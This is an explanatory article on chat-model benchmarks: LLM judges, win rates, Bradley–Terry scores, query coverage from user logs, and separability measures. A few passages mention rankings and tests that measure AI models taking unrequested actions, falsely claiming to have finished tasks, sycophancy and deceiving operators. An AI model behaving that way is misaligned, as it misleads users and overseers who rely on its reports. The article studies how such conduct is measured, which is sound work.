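# Designing benchmarks for chat-model alignment: coverage of user queries, difficulty and automatic updating

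## What a chat-alignment benchmark measures

A chat-alignment benchmark is a set of open-ended requests with a method for scoring the answers. Developers and researchers use it to compare how well chat models serve their users. A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The requests resemble what people type into these assistants, such as asking for help to rewrite a letter, find the bug in a program or plan a week in Lisbon. A person or another model judges which answer is better, because most of the requests have no single correct answer and so cannot be marked against a key like a multiple-choice exam.

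Much depends on the queries, which are users' requests together with any earlier conversation turns they rely on. They should cover what users ask and be hard enough to tell strong models apart. The benchmark's maintainers should also be able to replace them, using a repeatable automatic procedure, before developers have fitted their models to the old ones. A benchmark that does well on one of these criteria often does worse on another.

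### Alignment as service to the user

"Alignment" has a narrow meaning in this literature. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used it to mean agreement with human preference on open-ended tasks, such as following instructions accurately over several turns. They were prompted by a mismatch between human preference and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. People strongly prefer models trained on conversations to base models, which have only learned to continue text, but the difference barely showed in MMLU scores. The base model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations, scored 52.1. On the paper's own open-ended test, marked out of ten, they scored 2.61 and 6.39.

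Alignment in this sense is separate from whether a model would deceive its operators or help someone build a weapon. Testing for such behaviour requires different queries and scoring, and a model may do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Zheng and colleagues conceded that their paper stressed helpfulness and largely neglected safety. Arena, a public website where people vote on models' answers, now has rankings for both senses. In October 2026 it added an "alignment" ranking which, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), covers whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's models were prominent at the top of the preliminary version. In Arena's ordinary preference ranking, as summarised in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's models held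 the first three places in late November. This contrast is what one would expect if the two rankings measure different things, but it is only suggestive because the dates differ by some weeks.

Preference is also an imperfect measure of how well an answer serves the user. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) treated Arena's votes as only a "silver standard", because voters may focus on an answer's surface features and miss whether it is true.

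### One query, from answer to verdict

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark with a typical design, built from queries sent to Arena. Each tested model answers the same 500 queries, and an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The baseline is the same for every tested model, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. A statistical step then turns the judge's verdicts into one score per model.

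One user asked for a folk-style melody in ABC notation, which represents music with letters and numbers. GPT-4 gave a tune in G major, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one in C major with a friendly sentence before and after it. The judge received the query and both answers, labeled A and B. Its instructions were to write its own answer first, then look for mistakes in the other two, then weigh how helpful, relevant and concise they were. It wrote a tune in D major, found GPT-4's melody more traditional in structure, marked a rest in the other as a flaw, and rated A slightly better. The five-grade scale runs from "A significantly better" through a tie to "B significantly better".

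A folk musician may well give the same verdict, but the judge's reasoning is weak. Although both tunes are marked as 4/4, each of GPT-4's bars has two beats and each of GPT-3.5 Turbo's has three. The judge described both as being in 4/4 time and reported no significant mistakes.

Because judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, Li and colleagues run every comparison twice with the order reversed, which makes 1,000 judgements for each tested model. The simplest win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, with a tie counting as half. Dubois and colleagues define it more generally as the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer across all queries, times 100. A model compared with itself must get 50%. Arena-Hard-Auto differs from a simple count by giving heavy losses more weight than slight ones. Three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored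 between 18.9% and 24.8% against the GPT-4 baseline, so their folk tune result was typical.

### Why compare answers instead of marking them

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) asks human voters to choose between two answers instead of marking each out of ten, because a large crowd cannot share one marking scheme but anybody can say which answer they prefer. Later evidence from the same platform supports this choice, because voters raised their standards without changing their minds about which model was better. Voters could also declare that both answers were bad, which is an absolute verdict. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when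 most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

An LLM judge does not become stricter over time as long as the same model is used. If the judge model changes, Zheng and colleagues expect absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results. However, pairwise evaluation can require many comparisons, since 20 models form 190 pairs. Comparing each model with a shared baseline reduces this to one set of comparisons per model.

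### From verdicts to a ranking

On Arena there is no common baseline, and models meet different opponents. A model that wins 60% of its votes against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, deals with this by giving every model a single strength and assuming that the chance of winning depends only on the difference:

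P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models. Equal strengths give each model 50%, a difference of 1 gives the stronger model 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences in strength affect these percentages, so one model's strength can be set to zero.

The formula also lets us compare two models that the judge never saw side by side. On Arena-Hard-Auto, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a win rate of 79.3% against the baseline, and one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had 23.3%. With the baseline at zero, their strengths are about 1.34 and −1.19. The difference of 2.53 implies that Sonnet would win about 93% of direct comparisons. This prediction depends on the assumption that a single number can describe each model's strength. For a model that excels at code but writes dull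 letters, that number is an average that depends on the mix of code and letters in the queries.

Every such score depends partly on chance, because a different 500 queries would have given a slightly different result. Bootstrapping estimates this variation by drawing 500 results at random from the original 500, with replacement, so that some results appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the win rate for this sample, then repeats the process many times (Li and colleagues used 100 rounds). The range that holds the middle 95% of these win rates is the confidence interval. The two verdicts on a query should be drawn together, since they concern the same two answers and are not independent evidence.

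A win rate is more precise when it is measured on more queries. Six wins in ten queries is a win rate of 60%, with a bootstrap interval from roughly 30% to 90%. The same 60% on 500 queries has an interval from about 56% to 64%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many queries. Arena's ranking for the first week of September, as given in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), had Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5 after 27,189 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 ± 4 after 72,099. Arena's points follow the convention of chess ratings, in which 400 points mean odds of ten to one, so a lead of two points means winning 50.3% of the time. That lead is also smaller than either margin of error, so these scores don't justify ranking one model above the other.

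A benchmark score can have a narrow confidence interval even when the judge is biased or the queries are the wrong ones, because resampling the same data reproduces any flaws in it.

### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench by hand in 2023. It has 80 two-turn tasks, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay. One task is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks the answers out of ten. The paper's larger purpose was to test whether a model could replace human judges. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with expert labellers on 85% of first-turn votes, and the labellers agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of ten on the benchmark, so even then better models had little room to score higher. MT-Bench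 is now mainly a reference point in research on LLM judges. *FairJudge* (2026), for example, cites it among the frameworks that established the method.

AlpacaEval has 805 single instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the web demonstration of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers and judges other models' answers against them. AlpacaEval's developers intended it as a quick check during development, but it became a public leaderboard. A revised version from 2024 corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Researchers have also used the benchmark to compare training methods, as in *RainbowPO* (2024), a study of ways to tune models on preference data. An old baseline can still serve that purpose, because the researcher wants to know whether one training method beats another, not which model is best.

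Chatbot Arena began in April 2023 as a university research project. Visitors type whatever they like, receive answers from two anonymous models, and vote before the site reveals the models' names. The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total at more than three million by the spring of 2025. The site was renamed LMArena and later Arena, a change that the encyclopaedia entry *Arena (AI platform)* dates to January 2026. Arena publishes a public ranking and sells an evaluation service, whose annualised revenue Constantin (2026) put at 100 million dollars in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Others have copied the format for specialised work, most recently data analysis in *DSArena* (2026).

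Researchers usually judge automatic benchmarks against Arena because it uses fresh queries and human votes, but these also make it too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to test a new version every few days. Li and colleagues put the cost of running Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic benchmark, at about 20 dollars per model.

### How the three demands arise

The choice of queries in an automatic benchmark can change the result. In the MT-Bench experiments, GPT-4's win rate averaged over all opponents was 72.2% on humanities questions, compared with 53.8% for GPT-3.5. On coding questions, the rates were 56.3% and 55.0%. Zheng and colleagues explain that the coding averages were close because both models failed some hard questions, and that GPT-4 was still significantly better when they compared the two directly. Someone who saw only the coding averages would have expected little difference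 between the models and given poor advice to a user who wanted help with history. A benchmark's coverage is how fully its queries span the kinds of request its intended users make.

A benchmark made of representative queries can struggle to distinguish models because much of what people ask is easy. Suppose two models answer 90% of queries equally well, so the judge picks each model half the time, and the better model wins 70% of the remaining, harder queries. Its overall win rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52%. With 500 queries, the confidence interval extends about four points either way, so this result can't be distinguished from a tie. If all 500 queries resembled the harder 10%, the same model would win 70%, a lead well outside the margin of error. A benchmark's ability to distinguish models by more than noise is called separability.

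Publishing a score that people care about also gives developers a reason to optimize for it. Dubois and colleagues found that telling AlpacaEval's baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its ordinary self from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they corrected for length, the models that fell furthest in the ranking were open ones trained on human feedback. They thought this was consistent with developers having exploited the bias toward longer answers, though it does not prove intent. That weakness was in the scoring rule. Fixed queries create another, because copies of them can end up in training data (contamination) and developers can also train on similar material. In both cases, the score rises more than the model's usefulness does.

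### What practitioners asked for

People who work with benchmarks have raised much the same points independently of this literature. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 of them in September 2024: eight in research, eight in or around products, and three in policy. The interviews covered AI benchmarks in general, not only those for chat. The sample was small, US-based, overwhelmingly male, and partly recruited through participants' contacts, so it is better evidence of what kinds of complaint exist than of how common they are.

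All the participants used benchmarks to compare models, but few trusted a score as a reason to act. A bad result could stop a project, but a good one was rarely enough to launch a product. One engineer compared scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but misleading for comparing two people. Academic researchers were more satisfied with benchmarks, since publishing often requires beating the previous score. One participant said that people run MT-Bench and similar tests "because everyone uses them".

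The participants wanted realistic data that matched the intended use, and help from experts in the field. Some wanted a human score for comparison. One, who built tests for industrial applications, kept the data private so that no model provider could train on it, which protects the test but also prevents outsiders from checking it. Another refused to reduce results to one figure, because improvements on one dimension often come with losses on another and developers may optimize for a single target. Asked for the final number, he would answer that "there's no final number". His objection applies to win rates, which are single figures. A policy researcher wanted tasks on which models already differ but which will not soon saturate (reach the point where the best models can no longer be told apart). He recommended a wide range of difficulty, which a benchmark made only of the hardest queries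 would not provide.

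## Coverage of what users ask

When developers call a benchmark's queries "diverse", they may mean that the queries differ from one another (variety), that each kind of query appears about as often as it does in real use (representativeness), or that the queries include rare requests where a bad answer does serious harm (importance). A set of queries can have any one of these qualities without the other two.

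### Three small query sets

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests a day. Of these, 600 are for help with an email, 300 are for a fact, 99 are about a computer program, and one is about whether two medicines are safe to take together. A developer wants to test the assistant with ten queries.

She might choose ten unrelated requests, such as a limerick, a chess problem, a Latin motto and a knitting pattern. That set would be varied, but with no emails in it, she would learn little from it about the assistant's ordinary work. Six requests for emails, three factual questions and one request for a program would match the real proportions almost exactly. However, all six emails could be apologies to a landlord for late rent, and the set would leave out the question about medicines. If she drew ten of the day's requests at random, she would have a 1% chance of including that question. Ten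 questions about mixing medicines would expose a dangerous assistant, but they wouldn't show whether it can write an email.

Even fairly large random samples can miss rare kinds of request. If a kind of request makes up one in a thousand queries, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none.

Survey statisticians deal with this by sampling rare groups more heavily and then correcting the weights. The developer could include 50 questions about medicines, enough to measure the assistant's performance on them, and calculate

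overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

where s is the score on each kind of request and w is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For a representative score, medicines get a weight of 0.001. If she thinks a bad answer about medicines does a thousand times as much harm as any other bad answer, their weight rises to about a half. No record of users' behaviour can supply that factor of a thousand. It is a judgement about harm, and she should publish it with the score.

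Consequential requests can be common. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through a tool that showed them only aggregated results. One group, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that in over half of the conversations people delegated work that affected others or was hard to undo. They did so most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money.

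### Where the queries come from

Many benchmark developers take queries from logs of real conversations. The Allen Institute for AI built one such log, WildChat, by hosting free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models. Visitors needed no account but had to agree to have their conversations collected. The largest public release, WildChat-4.8M, covers April 2023 to July 2025 and leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). Another log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has about a million conversations from Chatbot Arena and an early demo of the Vicuna model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that these conversations involved 25 models and came from up to 210,000 IP addresses.

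AI companies have far more data on what users ask, and it comes from the products people actually use. For privacy reasons they publish only summaries, so a benchmark developer can learn how common each kind of query is but still has to find the queries themselves elsewhere.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model assigned every message to one of 24 categories, such as translation or how-to advice. The model was also given up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "10 more" is unclear on its own. No person read the messages, but the researchers checked the model's labels against human ones on WildChat conversations.

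*How2Everything* (2026) applied the same classification to both public logs, which makes it possible to compare them with ChatGPT. These are some of the larger differences, as percentages of conversations:

| Kind of request | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or critiquing a text | 10.6 | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| Computer programming | 4.2 | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Specific information | 18.3 | 13.5 | 8.7 |
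| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Writing fiction | 1.4 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Data analysis | 0.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| How-to advice | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

A single number for the mismatch is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

D = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

p and q are each category's shares in the two sources, and D is the fraction of conversations that would have to change category for the two mixes to match. Over the full list of categories, D is 32% between ChatGPT and either public log. It is about 26% between the two logs, so they don't share a single bias that a developer could subtract.

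The public logs are slightly more varied than ChatGPT conversations. Two conversations picked at random fall into the same category 8.5% of the time in ChatGPT, 7.5% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 7.0% in WildChat. A developer who looked only at variety would therefore prefer the logs, even though their category proportions differ from those of ChatGPT, the largest chat product.

Such differences can change which model wins, even when the answers and the judge stay the same. For example, a model that beats its rival on 70% of programming queries and 48% of all others would win 50.9% overall with LMSYS-Chat-1M's share of programming queries, 49.9% with WildChat's and 48.9% with ChatGPT's.

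### One company's users are not everyone's

The ChatGPT column is not a neutral standard either. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business and education accounts, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. OpenAI's newer figures have a similar restriction, and OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that leaving out its coding product, Codex, and its business and education products understates use for work and study.

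The proportions also change quickly. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% in July 2025, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Technical help fell from 12% to around 5%, perhaps because programmers had moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. A benchmark that matched the mix in July 2024 would, a year later, have given too much weight to writing and technical help and too little to requests for information. OpenAI reported that multimedia requests, which a text-only benchmark can't cover, had reached 7.8% of messages after the release of a new image model in April 2026.

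Claude's users ask for different things. In the June report of its Economic Index, the latest in the series, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, which handles longer tasks, into more than 30 kinds of output. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth. These figures aren't fully comparable with the table, because an explanation of a programming error could count as an explanation under Anthropic's scheme and as programming under OpenAI's. Still, a sixth is more than twice the 7.6% that programming, mathematics and data analysis together make up in ChatGPT, so Claude's chat users seem closer to the public logs on technical work. They also use it less for private purposes. Personal conversations made up around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, whereas 73% of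 ChatGPT messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with paid work. The gap is partly due to definitions, since Anthropic counts coursework separately.

Anthropic also found that what users ask varies with the date and hour. On April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. At six in the evening, recipe requests were at 2.3 times their average rate. A benchmark built from one week in May would contain few tax questions, and nobody looking at the queries alone would notice the gap.

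### Clusters, thresholds and limits per user

A taxonomy includes only the categories its designers thought of, and it can hide large differences within them. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, examined 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian users and found frequent references to local laws, regulators, schools and public services. Questions about tenants' rights in Sydney and in Chicago may both count as "specific information", but a model could answer only one correctly. The researchers also found that Australians used the chatbot more for work than ChatGPT users worldwide did. That comparison can't separate the effect of the country from that of the website, because the Australian data came from WildChat and the worldwide data from OpenAI.

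Clustering needs no categories in advance. An embedding model turns each query into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm then groups lists that lie close together, and the developer can check how many groups contain at least one benchmark query. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

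The developer can also set a similarity threshold and measure the share of real requests that have a close match in the benchmark. Suppose that for four real requests the most similar benchmark queries score 0.97, 0.88, 0.81 and 0.62. Coverage is 75% with a threshold of 0.80, 50% with 0.85 and 25% with 0.95. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the developer also gives the threshold and the embedding model. Developers also use high thresholds to remove near copies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a threshold of 0.95 in its study of Arena.

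Queries with similar wording can differ in ways that matter to the user. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "Can I take paracetamol with vitamin C?" are likely to land in the same cluster, although only the first combination carries a serious risk of bleeding. When someone pastes in a long contract, the contract can dominate the embedding, so a request for a summary may land in the same cluster as a request for a loophole. Clusters also don't directly measure how much the user already knows.

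Heavy users can also skew a sample of requests. If one person sends 901 requests and 99 people send one each, a random sample will mostly reflect that person's interests. With a limit of six requests per user, the heavy user's share falls from 90% to just under 6%. Chatterji and colleagues used a limit of six messages in one of their samples. A limit moves the score away from the average request and towards the average user, so whether to use one depends on what the score is supposed to describe. A limit is particularly necessary for WildChat, because research cited in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that "power users" dominate it more than they dominate a random sample of Microsoft's Copilot logs.

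Limits per person are often hard to apply to public data. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers or dates, as *RAW* (2026) points out, so nobody can tell which conversations came from the same person. WildChat includes a scrambled version of each internet address, but people in an office can share one address, and one person can use several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes a worse problem in WildChat-4.8M, where the number of conversations jumped later in the collection period. One or more people were using the free service to run large batches of identical prompt templates for tasks such as translation and picking out names. The number of distinct addresses jumped too, so a limit per address would not have solved the problem. Removing near copies would catch many of these prompts. The paper instead dropped everything from September 2024 onwards, which also removed the newest conversations.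 The batches may also have inflated some of WildChat's shares in the table above.

### Requests that people keep off public sites

People have good reason not to type an embarrassing symptom or a confidential contract into a website that will publish the conversation. This may be why health and related topics make up 5.7% of ChatGPT conversations but little more than 1% of those in either public log, though the gap could also arise if the public sites' visitors were younger or more technical. However, *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that a free chatbot that offered anonymity by not requiring a login may have attracted people who wanted explicit or prohibited content, a kind of use that recent company reports do not mention.

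The mismatch caused problems in Anthropic's project with outside researchers, who first tested their classification questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the labels. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replayed old conversations with new models to predict how often the models would misbehave after release. Recent ChatGPT conversations gave more accurate predictions than WildChat, but WildChat was still useful for ordinary chat. A log that is good enough for predicting misbehaviour could still give the wrong ranking of models on helpfulness.

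### Arena's visitors

Arena's prompts are more recent than those in any published log, but its users are also self-selected, and the mix of languages they write in has changed. A chart of monthly shares in *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows English falling from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. The paper's text gives a smaller change, with other languages rising from 23.9% to 43.5%, which would leave English at 56.5%. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. What the site offers therefore affects who uses it, and a model that is good at Russian could have gained on its rivals without improving.

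Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 English words. That is enough for a letter or a short program but not for a long contract or a thesis chapter. A taxonomy wouldn't reveal this gap, because "summarise this page" and "summarise this book" belong to the same category.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena's users are disproportionately developers, which could mean its prompts include too many puzzles, mathematics problems and questions such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about language. It includes a count in a released sample of 33,000 prompts, in which dozens mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. This suggests something about users' tastes but can't establish their occupations. Better evidence comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset collected partly from Arena, in which the programming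 share is three times ChatGPT's.

### Different people with the same request

A list of opening requests, however representative, doesn't show how different people would continue the conversation. A log doesn't show this either, because it contains only what one person said in reply to one model. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used simulated users to test 20 models on 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. A language model played the user, following a card, hidden from the tested assistant, that described the person's knowledge, preferences and manner. In every domain except mathematics, the different users of a given task started from the same opening question and the same first reply from the assistant, so their conversations differed only after that point.

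The researchers scored task success separately from how well the assistant met the user's needs. In coding, for example, tests checked whether the program worked, while a judge model assessed whether the assistant had met the requests the user had actually expressed. Each need counted as 1 if the assistant met it, 0.5 if it partly met it and 0 if it did not.

Averaged over the models, the gap in task scores between the best-served and worst-served kinds of user was 9.0 points out of 100 in customer service, 8.1 in coding, 7.0 in health, 3.1 in finance and 1.6 in mathematics. Some of this is chance, because the highest and lowest of several noisy averages will differ even if the users make no difference. The health result is harder to attribute to chance, because all 20 models covered more of the questions a clinician should ask when the patient was informed and forthcoming than when the patient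 was a private, hurried novice. In one case the informed patient volunteered findings from an examination, blood tests and an MRI scan, and the assistant's coverage rose from 55 to 90. A benchmark written by experts who phrase every query well would not reveal this weakness.

Models often completed the task without meeting all of the user's needs. Of 4,594 coding conversations that ended with a working program and were scored on needs, 43.8% left at least one need wholly or partly unmet. Models also ranked differently on the two measures, with GPT-6 Sol fifteenth on completing tasks and second on meeting needs.

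Deng and colleagues chose their personas by hand and did not measure how common such people are, so the benchmark adds variety among users without being representative of them. A developer can use it to find out which kinds of users a model serves badly, but not how many people that affects. In the five domains with a comparable check, an audit found that the simulated "user" had kept to the card and the facts in 95.7% of conversations. The simulator therefore usually followed its instructions, but the audit does not show whether real patients or customers would behave in the same way.

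### The API and the chat window

Coverage also depends on how the query reaches the model. Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets programs send requests directly. Ordinary users type into a website or app, where the company adds hidden instructions and may process the request in other ways. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts by both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They used questions from nine benchmarks on knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They asked each question five times, always in a fresh chat, with personalisation off and web search off or discouraged.

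Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat interface than through the API, with a standard error of 1.1, and all seven systems did worse. The average loss ranged from 1.9 points for one version of Gemini 3 Flash to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT 5.4 Thinking lost 19 points. Answers were also slightly less consistent in the interface, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

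For a benchmark that ranks models, the order matters more than the average loss. The rank correlation between the API and interface results averaged 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking led GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but trailed it by 90.8% to 93.9% in the interface. The rankings agreed least when the systems had similar scores. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where scores ran from about 92% to 96%, and 0.96 on a knowledge test where they ran from about 12% to 63%. With only seven systems, small random errors could change the order of close scores even if the choice between API and interface made no difference, so the low MMLU correlation is weak evidence by itself.

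Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the interface. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the interface's, but the average gap in scores, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness and reasoning settings did not explain the gap either. They could not confirm that a company served exactly the same model by both routes, so some of the gap may come from the model itself. Their questions had short answers that a program could mark, so the results don't show how far the ranking would move on open-ended requests, where the hidden instructions may have more influence on tone, length and how readily the model asks a question back.

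## Separability, ceiling effects and saturation

A benchmark may cover everything users ask and still not show which of two models is better, as with the close MMLU scores in the API comparison. Researchers have proposed several measures of separability, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same benchmark. Many papers do not address the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

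### Counting the pairs that stand apart

Li and colleagues proposed a measure called separability with confidence, which is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. If three models have intervals of 70–74, 65–69 and 63–67, only the last two overlap, so separability is two pairs out of three, or 67%.

In 2024 they used this and other measures to compare Arena-Hard-Auto with MT-Bench and the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval. They tested 20 models, which form 190 pairs, and used Arena's English ranking from April 2024 as the standard for human preference.

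| Measure (2024 results) | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability with confidence | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Spearman correlation with Arena | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Kendall correlation with Arena | 80.0% | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Pair-rank Brier score (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Arena-Hard-Auto separated 166 pairs, AlpacaEval 158 and MT-Bench 43. The Spearman correlation, a common way to check a benchmark against Arena, hardly reflects this difference. Its formula is

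1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + …) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings and n is the number of models. Suppose that in a ranking of 20 models the first and second swap places, then the third and fourth, and so on to the bottom. Every d is 1, and the correlation is still 98.5%. Someone choosing between the top two models would pick the wrong one. The Kendall correlation, which counts pairs in the wrong order, is a little stricter and falls to 89.5%. Neither takes any account of uncertainty, so MT-Bench could put the models in roughly the right order while leaving 147 of the 190 pairs too close to call.

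MT-Bench's separability is low partly because it has only 80 tasks. Increasing that number to 500 would alone make its confidence intervals 2.5 times narrower. AlpacaEval's developers did not select its 805 instructions for difficulty, yet it separated only eight fewer pairs of models than Arena-Hard-Auto. This suggests that adding queries can increase separability, as can using harder ones. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), which presents a benchmark of questions about tables, reports separability of 38% on one of its datasets, just over 71% on another and 79% on all of them together. The paper treats this as a reason to use varied datasets, but combining datasets also adds questions, which would increase separability anyway.

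The percentage also depends on which models are compared. The 20 models included Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 33B, which win only about a tenth of their comparisons with the baseline, and any benchmark can separate those from GPT-4. On a longer leaderboard in the same paper, the top five models had win rates between 77.6% and 79.3%, with intervals of 1.7 to 2.7 points each way, so the intervals overlap for all ten pairs. A benchmark can therefore have 87% separability across a wide range of models and still not separate any of the models that a buyer would consider.

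### Separating models in the right order

Li and colleagues also tried two sets of 500 queries drawn at random from Arena, with one judgement per query. These separated 74.7% and 76.3% of model pairs, compared with 80.5% for Arena-Hard-Auto under the same shortened procedure. Their Spearman correlations with Arena were much lower, at 64.7% and 72.5% compared with 94.7%, a gap that would not have been apparent from separability alone.

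Agreement with confidence is meant to catch such cases. A pair of models counts as 1 if the benchmark and Arena both separate them and put them in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. The score is the average over all pairs. Under this definition, agreement can't exceed separability, because any pair the benchmark fails to separate counts as 0. Yet agreement is higher than separability in two of the three published results, at 90.9% against 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto and 26.6% against 22.6% for MT-Bench. The averages must leave out some pairs, perhaps those that Arena's own votes don't separate, so 90.9% isn't a share of all pairs. The figures can still be used to compare the three benchmarks.

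The pair-rank Brier score adapts a measure from weather forecasting. For each pair of models, resampling the queries many times gives a probability p that one model beats the other on the benchmark. The pair's score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if Arena also ranks that model higher and 0 if it doesn't. If Arena ranks the model higher, a probability of 60% scores 0.16 and one of 90% scores 0.01. If Arena ranks it lower, they score 0.36 and 0.81, so the measure penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one. A benchmark that gave every pair 50% would average 0.25.

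One of the random query sets scored 0.215, little better than a coin toss, even though it separated three-quarters of the pairs. AlpacaEval scored 0.11, worse than MT-Bench's 0.09, although it separated nearly four times as many pairs. AlpacaEval evidently gave high probabilities to some orders that Arena's voters reversed, whereas MT-Bench gave no confident order for most pairs.

### How many queries a comparison needs

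If every query ends in a win or a loss and a model wins about half of them, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.25/n). For 500 queries, this is 2.2 points, and the 95% interval extends 4.4 points each way. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the win rates are about 8.8 points apart. An ordinary test for two independent samples requires a gap of only 6.2 points, because the standard error of a difference is only √2 times that of a single score. Two models can therefore differ significantly even though their intervals overlap.

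Arena-Hard-Auto's published intervals are narrower than this, about 2.5 points each way for models near 50%. Some of the difference arises because ties and slight preferences vary less than outright wins and losses. If the researchers treated the two orderings of each query as independent when resampling, this would also have narrowed the intervals by a factor of up to 1.4 and overstated separability.

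A 2-point gap needs about 4,800 queries to reach significance, nearly ten times as many as Arena-Hard-Auto has. With that many queries, a developer comparing two models that truly differ by 2 points would detect the difference only half the time, since half of all samples show a smaller gap. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,800 queries.

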